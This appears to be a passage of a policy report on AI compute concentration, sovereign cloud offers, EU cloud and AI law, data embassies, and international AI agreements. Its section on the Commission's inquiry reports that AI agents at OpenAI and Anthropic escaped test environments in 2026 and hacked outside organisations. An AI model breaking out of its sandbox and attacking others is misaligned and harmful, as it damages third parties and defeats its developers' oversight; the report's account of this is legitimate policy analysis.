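Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how many data centres are exposed to such claims. They searched for projects in 193 countries by putting a standard question about "sovereign compute projects" to the AI search tool Perplexity, then checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with about $360 billion of investment in total. The data end in the third quarter of 2024.

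The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. Companies that only supplied money or hardware did not count. Most projects don't disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a rough proxy for compute:

| Operator | Projects (per cent) | Investment (per cent) | Investment in AI projects (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
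| US company | 18 | 48 | 56 |
| Chinese company, including in China | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Domestic company in any other country | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| Other foreign company | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| None identified | 53 | 36 | 25 |

US companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for 48 per cent of the investment, because their projects are much larger. Where the operator is known, their share of investment is about 75 per cent. The biggest gap in the data is the investment with no identified operator. If US companies operated all of it, their share of the total would be 84 per cent. Chinese companies' projects outside China make up only 1 per cent of the investment, so China's legal claims probably cover little compute abroad, although in eight countries Chinese companies account for all the investment with a known operator. The sample is also clearly biased because it depends on public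 reports, and the researchers think it underestimates Chinese companies in particular.

Richardson and colleagues go on to estimate that the United States could have legal claims over 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity. They add the 54 per cent that the research firm Synergy places in the United States to the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

Synergy's figure is for hyperscale data centres, which do many things besides AI. Epoch AI's estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute is in the United States is a better starting point. Applying the 56 per cent American share of investment in AI projects abroad to the other 28 per cent brings the American total to about 88 per cent. That is probably too high, since US companies operate very little of the compute in China. If none of China's 10 per cent is counted as American, the total is about 82 per cent.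 Both totals are rough because they assume that a dollar of investment buys the same compute everywhere.

The US government can send an order to an American operator, but the operator may not be able to carry it out. Equinix, for example, is on the study's list of operators, but it mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own servers, and it may have no access to their data. The host state may also forbid what the US government demands. Richardson and colleagues accept that real control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

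A domestic operator doesn't prove independence either. In every AI project for which the researchers could find chip information, the chips were American designs. A government can therefore have a local building and a local operator, two of the three levels of compute sovereignty, and still need American permission to expand.

### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order imposing sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. US companies need permission to provide services to a sanctioned person, and a wilful violation can be a crime. Khan's work email was on a Microsoft service.

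The court's account comes mainly from its staff, who told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Khan's British bank accounts were also blocked.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company's actions had not involved any "cessation of services to the ICC", JusticeInfo reports. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that "resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and had never suspended its services to the court.

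These accounts agree that Khan lost access to his email and that the court as an institution kept its service, but they leave unclear who made the decision. A Microsoft representative later told British MPs that the court had turned off the email, "not Microsoft". The company then apologised for an inaccuracy and asked Parliament to correct the record, according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, which summarises a report in The Register. The correction makes it harder to believe that the court acted alone, but it doesn't establish that Microsoft acted against the court's wishes.

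Lawfare calls the case an ambiguous precedent. It more clearly illustrates the importance of a provider's nationality. The sanctions bound Microsoft because it is a US company, and would have done so even if all the court's emails had been on a server in the Netherlands. The CLOUD Act was not involved, because nobody was asking for data. Washington had sanctioned only an individual. If it sanctioned the court itself, Microsoft would probably need a US licence to go on serving it, and Smith's assurance would be worth much less.

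### Sovereign cloud offers

US cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services to governments that worry about such orders. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) sorts these services into three tiers by how much the US company gives up.

In the lowest tier, the American company still owns and runs the cloud but adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud. The US can still demand the data, but without the keys, what Microsoft hands over can be unreadable. This works better for stored files than for AI, because a chip normally has to work on decrypted data. Confidential computing reduces this problem by decrypting the data only inside a protected part of the chip. The ban on serving sanctioned customers still applies in full. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge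 in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that this promise amounts to admitting that the companies could receive such an order.

In the middle tier, a local company runs the cloud with American technology. The French defence company Thales owns a majority of S3NS, which uses Google's software, and two other French companies own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. The Chinese company 21Vianet has operated Microsoft's cloud in China under a similar arrangement for years. This largely removes the United States' claim to apply its law. Google can't be made to hand over data that it doesn't control, and a French operator can keep serving a customer whom the United States has sanctioned. But the operator still needs software updates from Google. US law could cut those off, which would make the service less secure over time. A French parent company that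 does a lot of business in the United States may also be within reach of American courts.

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls between the two. Staff living in the EU run it separately from the rest of Amazon's network, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. Most US sanctions programmes don't directly bind a foreign subsidiary, but they stop its American parent from helping it provide a forbidden service. Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower than that of the French ventures.

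The highest tier is a cloud with no connection to the provider's global network, and sometimes none to the internet. Local staff with security clearance manage it, usually for defence or intelligence agencies. The American company can't remotely read the data or switch off the machines, so US orders to it have little immediate effect. Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how isolated some of these systems are. The systems also still depend on the supplier for maintenance and replacement parts.

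The US still claims authority over the chips under all three tiers, and over those in the "AI factories" that Nvidia has helped set up in 25 countries, often with national telephone companies. Nvidia promises that local operation will keep the work out of foreign authorities' reach. This is plausible for the data, but the chips remain subject to US export controls, which considerably delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. A country that replaces an American cloud company with its own operator may buy more from Nvidia directly.

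### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

Three non-EU companies have over 70 per cent of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June. The proposal would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services and require public bodies to buy services with a suitable level. It was still going through the legislative process on 18 November, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) was last updated.

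The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). For a provider under American control, they come down to this:

| Level | Can a US-controlled provider qualify? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, if it is established in the EU and normally keeps infrastructure and data there | The provider itself |
| 2 | Yes, if it can prevent foreign access to data, foreign disruption and the enforcement of foreign sanctions | Independent auditor |
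| 3 | Only if the Commission recognises the United States as meeting certain conditions | Independent auditor |
| 4 | No | Independent auditor |

Level 1 strengthens the host's claim and does not affect the American claims. It may restrict Chinese companies more, because it excludes foreign-controlled providers whose home country requires them to report software flaws to the authorities before the flaws are known to have been exploited. A 2021 Chinese rule requires prompt reports of this kind.

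Level 2 is meant to make American orders ineffective while allowing American ownership to continue. An EU subsidiary would have to show that its parent can neither access the data nor make the subsidiary enforce US sanctions that European law doesn't accept. The law firm William Fry thinks a US provider might have to ring-fence its European business to a significant degree. It is hard to predict whether this separation would hold up against a determined American court, since the parent's duties under US law would not change.

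Levels 3 and 4 remove the claims of the owner's home state much more convincingly, because they normally exclude foreign-controlled providers. Level 3 makes an exception for countries that, among other things, cannot compel a provider to disrupt its service or enforce sanctions that lack a basis in European law. William Fry concludes that the CLOUD Act in practice excludes a US company acting alone from level 3. The condition on sanctions looks like an even bigger obstacle after the Khan case. Read strictly, it could also exclude other allies with independent sanctions policies.

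The annex expressly excludes hardware, including chips, from the criteria at every level. Another article lets buyers of innovative services give credit for European hardware, but this must be "ancillary and not decisive" to the award. A European cloud company could therefore reach level 4 using Nvidia chips and then fail to get a licence for more of them. Since almost no European alternatives exist, a stricter rule would probably have left public bodies with no AI service to buy.

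The act may also change less than its four levels suggest. William Fry expects about a fifth of public-sector work to be at level 2, and a copy of its analysis on Mondaq puts the Commission's working assumption for level 4 at around 1 per cent. If level 3 is also small, most public-sector work could stay with US companies at level 1. Public bodies may ignore the levels if no adequate recognised service exists or if using one would be disproportionately expensive, and private companies are mostly free to choose. Warso and Irion argue in Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help a European alternative grow. Several companies and groups, mostly from outside the EU, object that it discriminates against foreign companies. Both could be right, since the upper levels exclude American companies but may apply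 to very few contracts.

### Data embassies

A data embassy addresses a different problem, the host state's power over servers on its territory. It is a set of servers that the host agrees to treat as subject to another state's law. Estonia made the first such agreement, with Luxembourg, in 2017. It wanted copies of essential government records, such as its land and population registers, to survive an invasion or a major cyberattack. The servers are in a Luxembourg government data centre, and Luxembourg's authorities may not enter Estonia's part of it or seize the data without Estonia's permission. The two governments wrote a separate treaty because it was doubtful whether the rules protecting diplomatic premises and archives would cover a room of servers with no diplomats.

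Some states have since tried to offer the idea commercially. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that allows foreign customers' data in its data centres to remain subject to the customers' own law. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in 2025 that would let foreign governments, and in some cases private companies, run data centres there under foreign law. Such laws are a way for Gulf states with cheap energy to attract customers who distrust their courts.

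A data embassy can remove the host's legal claims, which neither sovereign clouds nor the EU's proposal is designed to do. But it depends on the host keeping its promise, because the host still controls the electricity, the network cables and the road to the building. Other legal claims also remain. If Amazon operated a French data embassy in Riyadh, the CLOUD Act and US sanctions would apply to Amazon just as they do in Paris. Export controls would also apply, because the chips would still be physically in Saudi Arabia. The November 2026 limits on renting compute to Chinese companies would apply as well.

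## Does control of compute explain why AI laws differ?

The EU's cloud proposal is partly a response to dependence on American companies, and Gulf states offer data embassies partly to attract foreign customers for their data centres. In both cases, a state's position in the AI supply chain seems to have affected its laws. Weymouth's theory of techno-blocs generalises this idea. It explains rules about chips and cloud services fairly well, but it explains the laws that govern AI models less well.

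### Weymouth's theory

In Weymouth's account, the commercial decisions of Nvidia, TSMC, the big cloud companies and developers such as OpenAI work much like rules. Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming platform, so switching to another company's chips is expensive. OpenAI sets the terms for using its best models. Weymouth calls these companies "digital warlords" because they control things governments need, and governments cannot fully command them.

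Trade institutions give governments little help. WTO rules bind states, so if Nvidia stopped selling to Kenyan companies for its own commercial reasons, Kenya would have no WTO claim against Nvidia. Many trade rules that do affect digital business protect the companies, for instance by requiring states to respect their intellectual property. International tax rules have a similar gap. They depend on where physical production happens, so a company whose main assets are software and patents can shift its profits to a low-tax country. When talks on a common solution stalled, several states introduced their own digital services taxes. Weymouth sees states acting alone or in small groups on AI too.

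A state's strategy depends on what it has to bargain with. The United States and China practise what Weymouth calls "AI mercantilism", using export controls and industrial policy to build capacity at home and hold back the other. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia align themselves with a supplier, offering money and energy in return for chips. The EU has few leading AI companies but many customers, so it requires companies that want to sell to them to obey its laws. Weymouth calls this "regulatory sovereignty". A state can belong to several blocs, and members of one bloc can have different strategies. France is financing data centres with Emirati money, while Germany is developing a public-sector system with OpenAI on a German company's cloud.

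The theory is hard to refute. States may restrain the companies or partner with them, and it is difficult to think of an AI policy that does neither. Weymouth also attributes states' strategies to their "geopolitical alignments, institutions, and positions in the AI stack", which makes the supply chain only one of three causes. Rivalry between states, an older explanation, fits the American chip controls at least as well. The controls cost Nvidia sales, but they were meant to hold back China and had little to do with reducing Nvidia's power.

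If control of compute drives AI law, states in similar positions in the supply chain should have similar laws, and a state's laws should change mainly when its position changes.

### Rules for general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compared AI policy in eight jurisdictions as it stood on 15 August 2026. For six of them, the main rules on general-purpose AI are roughly these:

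| Jurisdiction | Who has duties | What triggers them | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers that offer models in the EU | Offering a model; extra duties above 10^25 training operations | The European Commission's AI Office |
| United States | Nobody under a general federal AI law; frontier developers in California | In California, more than 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | California's attorney general |
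| China | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Offering the service; a security assessment if it could sway public opinion | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
| South Korea | AI companies, including some foreign ones | More than 10^26 operations plus two other tests; separately, use in sensitive fields | The Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Japan | Companies, which the government asks to cooperate | No threshold | The government, which can publicise non-compliance but not impose fines |
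| United Kingdom | No specific duties on model developers | Use in an area that an existing regulator covers | Existing regulators |

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes the most extensive duties. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

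The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report safety information, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

China has no single AI law either, but its rules on generative AI services are binding. They cover training data, security, labels on AI-generated content and what content chatbots may generate for users.

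South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is binding like the EU's law but much milder. Its largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, whereas the EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. For a company with $20 billion in sales, that is $600 million, about 30,000 times as much.

The EU has also postponed part of its AI Act. The Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment left the main duties for general-purpose models in place.

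That difference fits Weymouth's theory quite well. The general-purpose duties fall mostly on American developers, while the high-risk duties also affect thousands of European companies. Chatham House, a London think tank, attributes the delay to member states' worries about holding back potential European AI champions. But there were practical reasons too. The technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, and the general-purpose duties had already applied for a year.

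### 10^25 and 10^26 operations

The EU and South Korea both use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model above it gets extra scrutiny only if it is also state of the art and meets a test of how severe its effects could be.

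With 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak, a developer performs about 4 × 10^18 operations per second. It passes the two thresholds after:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 25 million seconds, or about 289 days

The EU would therefore presume that a model trained on this cluster for 100 days poses systemic risk, while South Korea and California would impose no extra duties based on its size.

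Thresholds like these can miss strong models that developers train efficiently. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 to train V3, its main model of late 2024. The H800 has about the same peak speed as the H100 for this kind of arithmetic, so if the chips ran at 40 per cent of peak, the total is about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU threshold. American chip controls may therefore push Chinese developers to train with less compute, which can keep their models below thresholds that American models exceed. The EU has a partial remedy, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

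The spread of compute thresholds counts against the idea that AI laws differ because states differ in their control of compute. Biden's order, California's SB 53 and the Korean law all use a threshold of 10^26 operations. California and South Korea chose the same number even though California is home to several frontier developers and South Korea to none. The simplest explanation is that later drafters copied earlier ones. The EU's high-risk category has spread even further. South Korea has a similar category for "high-impact" AI, and an expert on Chile's AI bill described the government's text as closely modelled on the EU's AI Act.

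### What came before the chip controls

The EU, China and the United States already had very different data laws when the United States imposed broad chip controls in October 2022, so the controls can't have caused those differences. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and China passed its Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law later that year.

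Weymouth could reply that dependence on American technology is older than the controls. American companies dominated cloud computing and social media well before 2022, and European politicians were already worried about it. This is a fair defence of the theory in its broad form, but it makes the cause the power of American technology companies in general, and AI compute was only a small part of that power at the time.

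The timing of the EU's rules on general-purpose models fits the theory more easily. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them. European legislators added one after ChatGPT's success and agreed on it in December 2023, when it was clear that most of the leading developers were American.

Legal changes and differences within a country are harder for the theory to explain. Trump revoked Biden's AI order 15 months after Biden signed it, although the United States still had most of the world's AI compute and its position in the supply chain had not changed. California and Texas share that national position, but Texas has no law like California's SB 53.

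### States in similar positions

South Korea and Japan are both rich American allies that buy their most advanced AI chips mainly from Nvidia, and neither has a frontier developer. South Korea has binding duties for large models, while Japan relies on guidance. South Korea has more bargaining power because of its memory chips, but it is unclear why this would make a government regulate its own AI companies more strictly.

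However, the practical difference is smaller than the contrast in legal form suggests. A Japanese expert consulted for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's guideline on government purchases of generative AI also gives suppliers a commercial reason to test their systems.

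France and the United Kingdom are similar in size and wealth, both have well-known AI companies, and both depend on American chips. Their AI laws differ mostly because of Brexit, and chips have little to do with it. The EU's AI Act applies in France. The United Kingdom had left the EU by the time the Commission proposed the Act, and has since asked existing regulators to apply five general principles within their own fields. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only those that companies choose to submit.

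The US and China have the most compute, yet their AI laws are very different. Weymouth argues that their foreign policies on AI are alike in many ways. At home, however, China tells developers what their chatbots may say about politics, which the US constitution would bar the federal government from doing.

### The mapping of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on states without frontier developers. Their sample covers 19 countries and territories, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, plus the EU. According to outside estimates as of 30 July 2026, no developer in any of them had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere came closest.

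The researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded 382 provisions in 101 documents, and 205 confirmed absences, where a full search found nothing on a subject. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision on all four subjects, but only 85 provisions, or 22 per cent of the total, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil have 44 of those, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Only two of the 136 provisions on evaluation are binding duties on the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. The paper's abstract counts only the EU's, which doesn't match its detailed findings. Outside the EU, no developer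 has a binding duty to report serious incidents.

Most of the binding rules apply to other companies, such as a bank that uses a chatbot, a website that carries deepfakes or a company that sells software to the government. Regulators usually had power over these companies already. About four in five of the public bodies involved existed before they had any AI role.

Schwab and colleagues think this pattern comes from the absence of a frontier developer. A government cannot easily control how a foreign company trains a model, so it regulates the companies that use the model within its borders. The researchers also scored each jurisdiction's general weight in AI governance, based on its economy, defence, resources and compute, diplomacy, institutions and international participation. These scores were poor predictors of the jurisdictions' laws. France ranked first but has no binding rules of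 its own on general-purpose AI beyond the EU's. Japan ranked third and has no binding provisions, while Brazil ranked twelfth and has 18.

This explanation is reasonable, but the sample tests it only weakly because it includes no jurisdiction with a frontier developer for comparison. If the United States and China also mostly regulate the companies that use AI, the pattern may have nothing to do with who builds it. One comparison in the paper supports this possibility. An earlier study of California's SB 53 found some of the same gaps in its reporting rules, including no duty to report near misses, even though the state has several frontier developers. The EU and South Korea are exceptions of the opposite kind, since they impose duties on developers without having a frontier developer at home.

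The study has other limits. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, partly for the languages they could read, so the percentages do not describe the whole world. Their categories draw heavily on the AI Act, which makes the EU's AI rules look more complete than they might by another standard. They also left out defence and national security, where dependence on foreign compute probably worries governments most.

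### Values, lobbying and investment

The best-known rival explanation is political values. In *Digital Empires* (2023), the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes three models of digital regulation. The American model is market-driven and based on trust in companies and free speech. The Chinese model is state-driven and uses technology for economic growth and political control. The European model is rights-driven, with the government protecting people from companies as well as from the state.

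Values explain the timing much better than compute does, because the three models appeared in privacy and internet law years before the chip controls. Values also explain the content of the rules. Only China requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and it would probably do so however many chips it had.

But AI policy has changed faster than values usually do. The market-driven United States now decides which foreign companies may rent 760 chips, and the rights-driven EU has postponed protections for job applicants. Bradford's models also do little to explain why South Korea legislated more firmly than Japan.

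Competition for investment explains some of these changes. Chatham House argues that governments have become less willing to restrict AI as they have come to see falling behind as an economic and security threat. It cites the EU's delay, looser rules in Japan and Trump's revocation of Biden's orders. This explanation partly overlaps with the compute one, since the small number of places to get AI companies and data centres is part of why states compete so hard for them. Concentration could therefore weaken AI laws indirectly, but if it did so everywhere, the laws would become more alike.

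Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding bills in their sample, while several countries with larger AI industries prefer voluntary rules. This fits the argument, since governments with less to lose may find strict rules easier to propose. But none of the four bills had become law by the end of July 2026. One expert the researchers consulted said that universities, businesses and civil society groups in Chile all opposed the government's text at public hearings.

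Lobbying is the hardest explanation to assess. Chatham House notes that an AI company can use its strategic importance to argue for lighter regulation, or use safety arguments to strengthen its market position, but it gives no figures on how often either works. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for the models that underlie chatbots, a position Mistral had lobbied for. The French government might have wanted to protect Mistral even without lobbying. The EU adopted binding rules, so the lobbying was at most a partial success.

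### Regulatory arbitrage and the Brussels effect

Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments have to trade off fragmentation against regulatory arbitrage, in which companies arrange their business so that the least demanding law applies. Companies may move investment or withhold products from a state whose rules are much stricter than its neighbours', but if every state writes rules to suit its own industry, they face a different rulebook in each market. Common rules would reduce both problems, but states disagree about what the rules should be because their industries differ. Lancieri therefore expects some harmonisation within clubs of states with similar interests, along with pressure towards isolation. These clubs resemble techno-blocs, but they could form over privacy or copyright even if every country had plenty of chips.

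A developer cannot avoid the AI Act by training a model abroad, because the Act applies to any general-purpose model offered in the EU. To avoid it, the developer has to keep the model off the EU market. Meta did this with one model in July 2024, when it said it would not offer EU users a version of Llama that could process images, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

Whether a company leaves a market because of its rules depends mostly on how much the market is worth to it. Suppose complying with a set of rules costs a developer $50 million a year. The developer would stay in a market where its annual profit before that cost is $2 billion, and leave one where it is $20 million. The EU can therefore set conditions that Kenya can't, although neither has a frontier developer.

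Companies sometimes follow EU rules everywhere, a pattern Bradford named the "Brussels effect" in 2012. This happens only when the market is too valuable to leave and making two versions of the product would be expensive. After the General Data Protection Regulation took effect, many companies rebuilt their data systems once and used them worldwide.

AI may be different. Schwab and colleagues describe a recent argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full European documentation, which costs little compared with the model. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so developers that sign it will in effect apply them worldwide. The first argument is probably right about ordinary paperwork. The second is stronger for the most capable models, because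 a developer that has to make its model refuse to help with biological weapons has little reason to train a more dangerous version for other countries.

### The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU is now testing how much it can achieve with a large market but not much compute. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests as the first test of the enforcement of the EU's AI law.

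Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to investigate suspected breaches of the rules for general-purpose AI, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

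The AI Act may not cover either incident, because it exempts research and testing before a model is on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The Commission's best argument for applying it is that Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. On that reading, a dangerous test could show that the developer had assessed its risks badly. But this duty applies only to models covered by the Act, so the argument may depend heavily on whether the tested models were already on sale in the EU or were unreleased versions.

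The Commission has already obtained answers from two American companies about events inside their laboratories. The British institute has more experience testing frontier models, but it has no legal power to demand such answers. So a government can influence frontier developers without owning the data centres they use.

The EU's influence over foreign AI developers has limits. Its officials can't search a laboratory in San Francisco, and its strongest sanction, keeping a model off the EU market, would also hurt the European companies that use it. The United States could retaliate as well. A developer might accept a fine and carry on, or keep its best models for internal use, where the EU's power is weakest.

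### How much concentration explains

Concentration explains laws about compute quite well. The EU would have little reason to propose four assurance levels for cloud services if European companies already owned most of the cloud, and the United States could not control chip sales in Malaysia if many countries made equally good chips.

Control of compute explains much less about the laws on AI models. If every country had chips in proportion to its population, China would probably still censor chatbots, the EU would still protect personal data more strictly than the United States, and American policy would still change with the president. South Korea and Japan might well have the laws they have now. Most of the differences among the six systems would probably remain.

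The EU's rules for general-purpose models are the most likely exception. If the EU had had several frontier developers of its own, it might have listened more to France, Germany and Italy in 2023 and settled for voluntary rules. If so, the concentration of compute made European law stricter and widened its gap with US law.

A European frontier developer would provide a better test of the compute explanation than current evidence does. If Mistral trained a model above 10^26 operations and France then pushed to weaken the general-purpose rules, the explanation would look considerably stronger. Researchers would still need to rule out a change of government or a general turn against regulation as the cause, since both have changed AI policy before.

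## Which international AI agreements exist, and who has joined?

Governments have endorsed many documents on AI since 2019, but few create legal obligations. Whether a text is a treaty depends mainly on whether the states meant to bind themselves under international law, and the wording is usually the best evidence. Treaties use "shall" to set out what states must do, and include terms for joining, leaving and settling disputes. Political declarations usually use verbs such as "intend", "encourage" and "support". A state that ignores a declaration does not break international law, though it may annoy its partners.

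Signing a treaty usually does not bind a state to its terms. Most treaties also require ratification, a formal acceptance that often follows a vote in parliament. Until it ratifies, a signatory only has to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and it can end that duty by announcing that it will not ratify. The United States did this in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

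### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate its partners' AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It is the closest arrangement so far to one of Weymouth's techno-blocs.

Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is short and cautious. Members "encourage" partnerships, "seek" ways to secure supply chains and "intend" to strengthen cooperation. The closest it comes to export controls is a sentence on the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies, which leaves each state's law unchanged. It creates no court, secretariat or penalties, and the European Commission has confirmed that it is not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). The version in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash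 AI potential* includes a paragraph, missing from the Lithuanian government's copy, that recalls President Trump's call for American economic leadership.

Pax Silica's membership has grown quickly. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counted eleven signatories early on. A summit in June 2026 added the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Kazakhstan and others, bringing the total to 24, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Such disagreements are less common with treaties, which normally have an official, called a depositary, who records the parties.

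Ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The declaration defines two classes of assets to protect, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software and know-how whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks and digital platforms. The declaration also proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

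The AI supply chain security declaration has no common list of controlled technologies and no binding system of joint export restrictions, according to Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). The first ten signatories did not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, which are home to the supply chain's two narrowest chokepoints, ASML and TSMC. Open Magazine reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were likely to sign the following week.

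There is little public evidence of spending on Pax Silica. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) found no records showing how much Congress had provided or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bean thinks the system's tracking data could help enforce American export controls on AI chips, which are legally binding although the initiative is not.

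Joining an agreement has not guaranteed easier access to chips. The new US licence requirement for chips sent to Singapore took effect four days after the country signed the San Francisco Declaration. The requirement treats Singaporean companies the same as companies in Indonesia, which is not a member.

China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by criticising closed and exclusive groups in AI, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of "politicizing and blockading" the supply chain. Some of America's allies also have doubts. Tao reports that France sees Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", and Guancha reports that some EU members worry about their freedom to regulate.

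### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and gives totals of ten African and twelve Asian signatories. No G7 country joined. The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony, but WAICO is independent of the UN.

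WAICO has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica because an agreement that creates an intergovernmental organisation is a treaty. Such treaties usually take effect once a set number of states ratify them. They typically require members to pay contributions and to let the organisation hold property and employ staff. The usual penalty for not paying is losing the right to vote.

Those are duties towards an organisation. Xinhua's summary of the agreement lists aims such as promoting cooperation and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", none of which specifies what a government must require of companies that train models. WAICO could acquire such rules later if its members let it adopt binding decisions or use it to negotiate further treaties. For now, a state can probably be a member without changing its AI laws.

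### The Council of Europe's convention

The most substantial AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. Eleven non-members helped to draft it, including the United States, Japan and Canada. Those three have signed it, as have the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU, but China took no part in the treaty.

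The convention requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, provide remedies for people whose rights AI systems violate, and consider whether to ban some uses. These duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's rules or address the risks by other means, a compromise that made it easier for the United States to sign.

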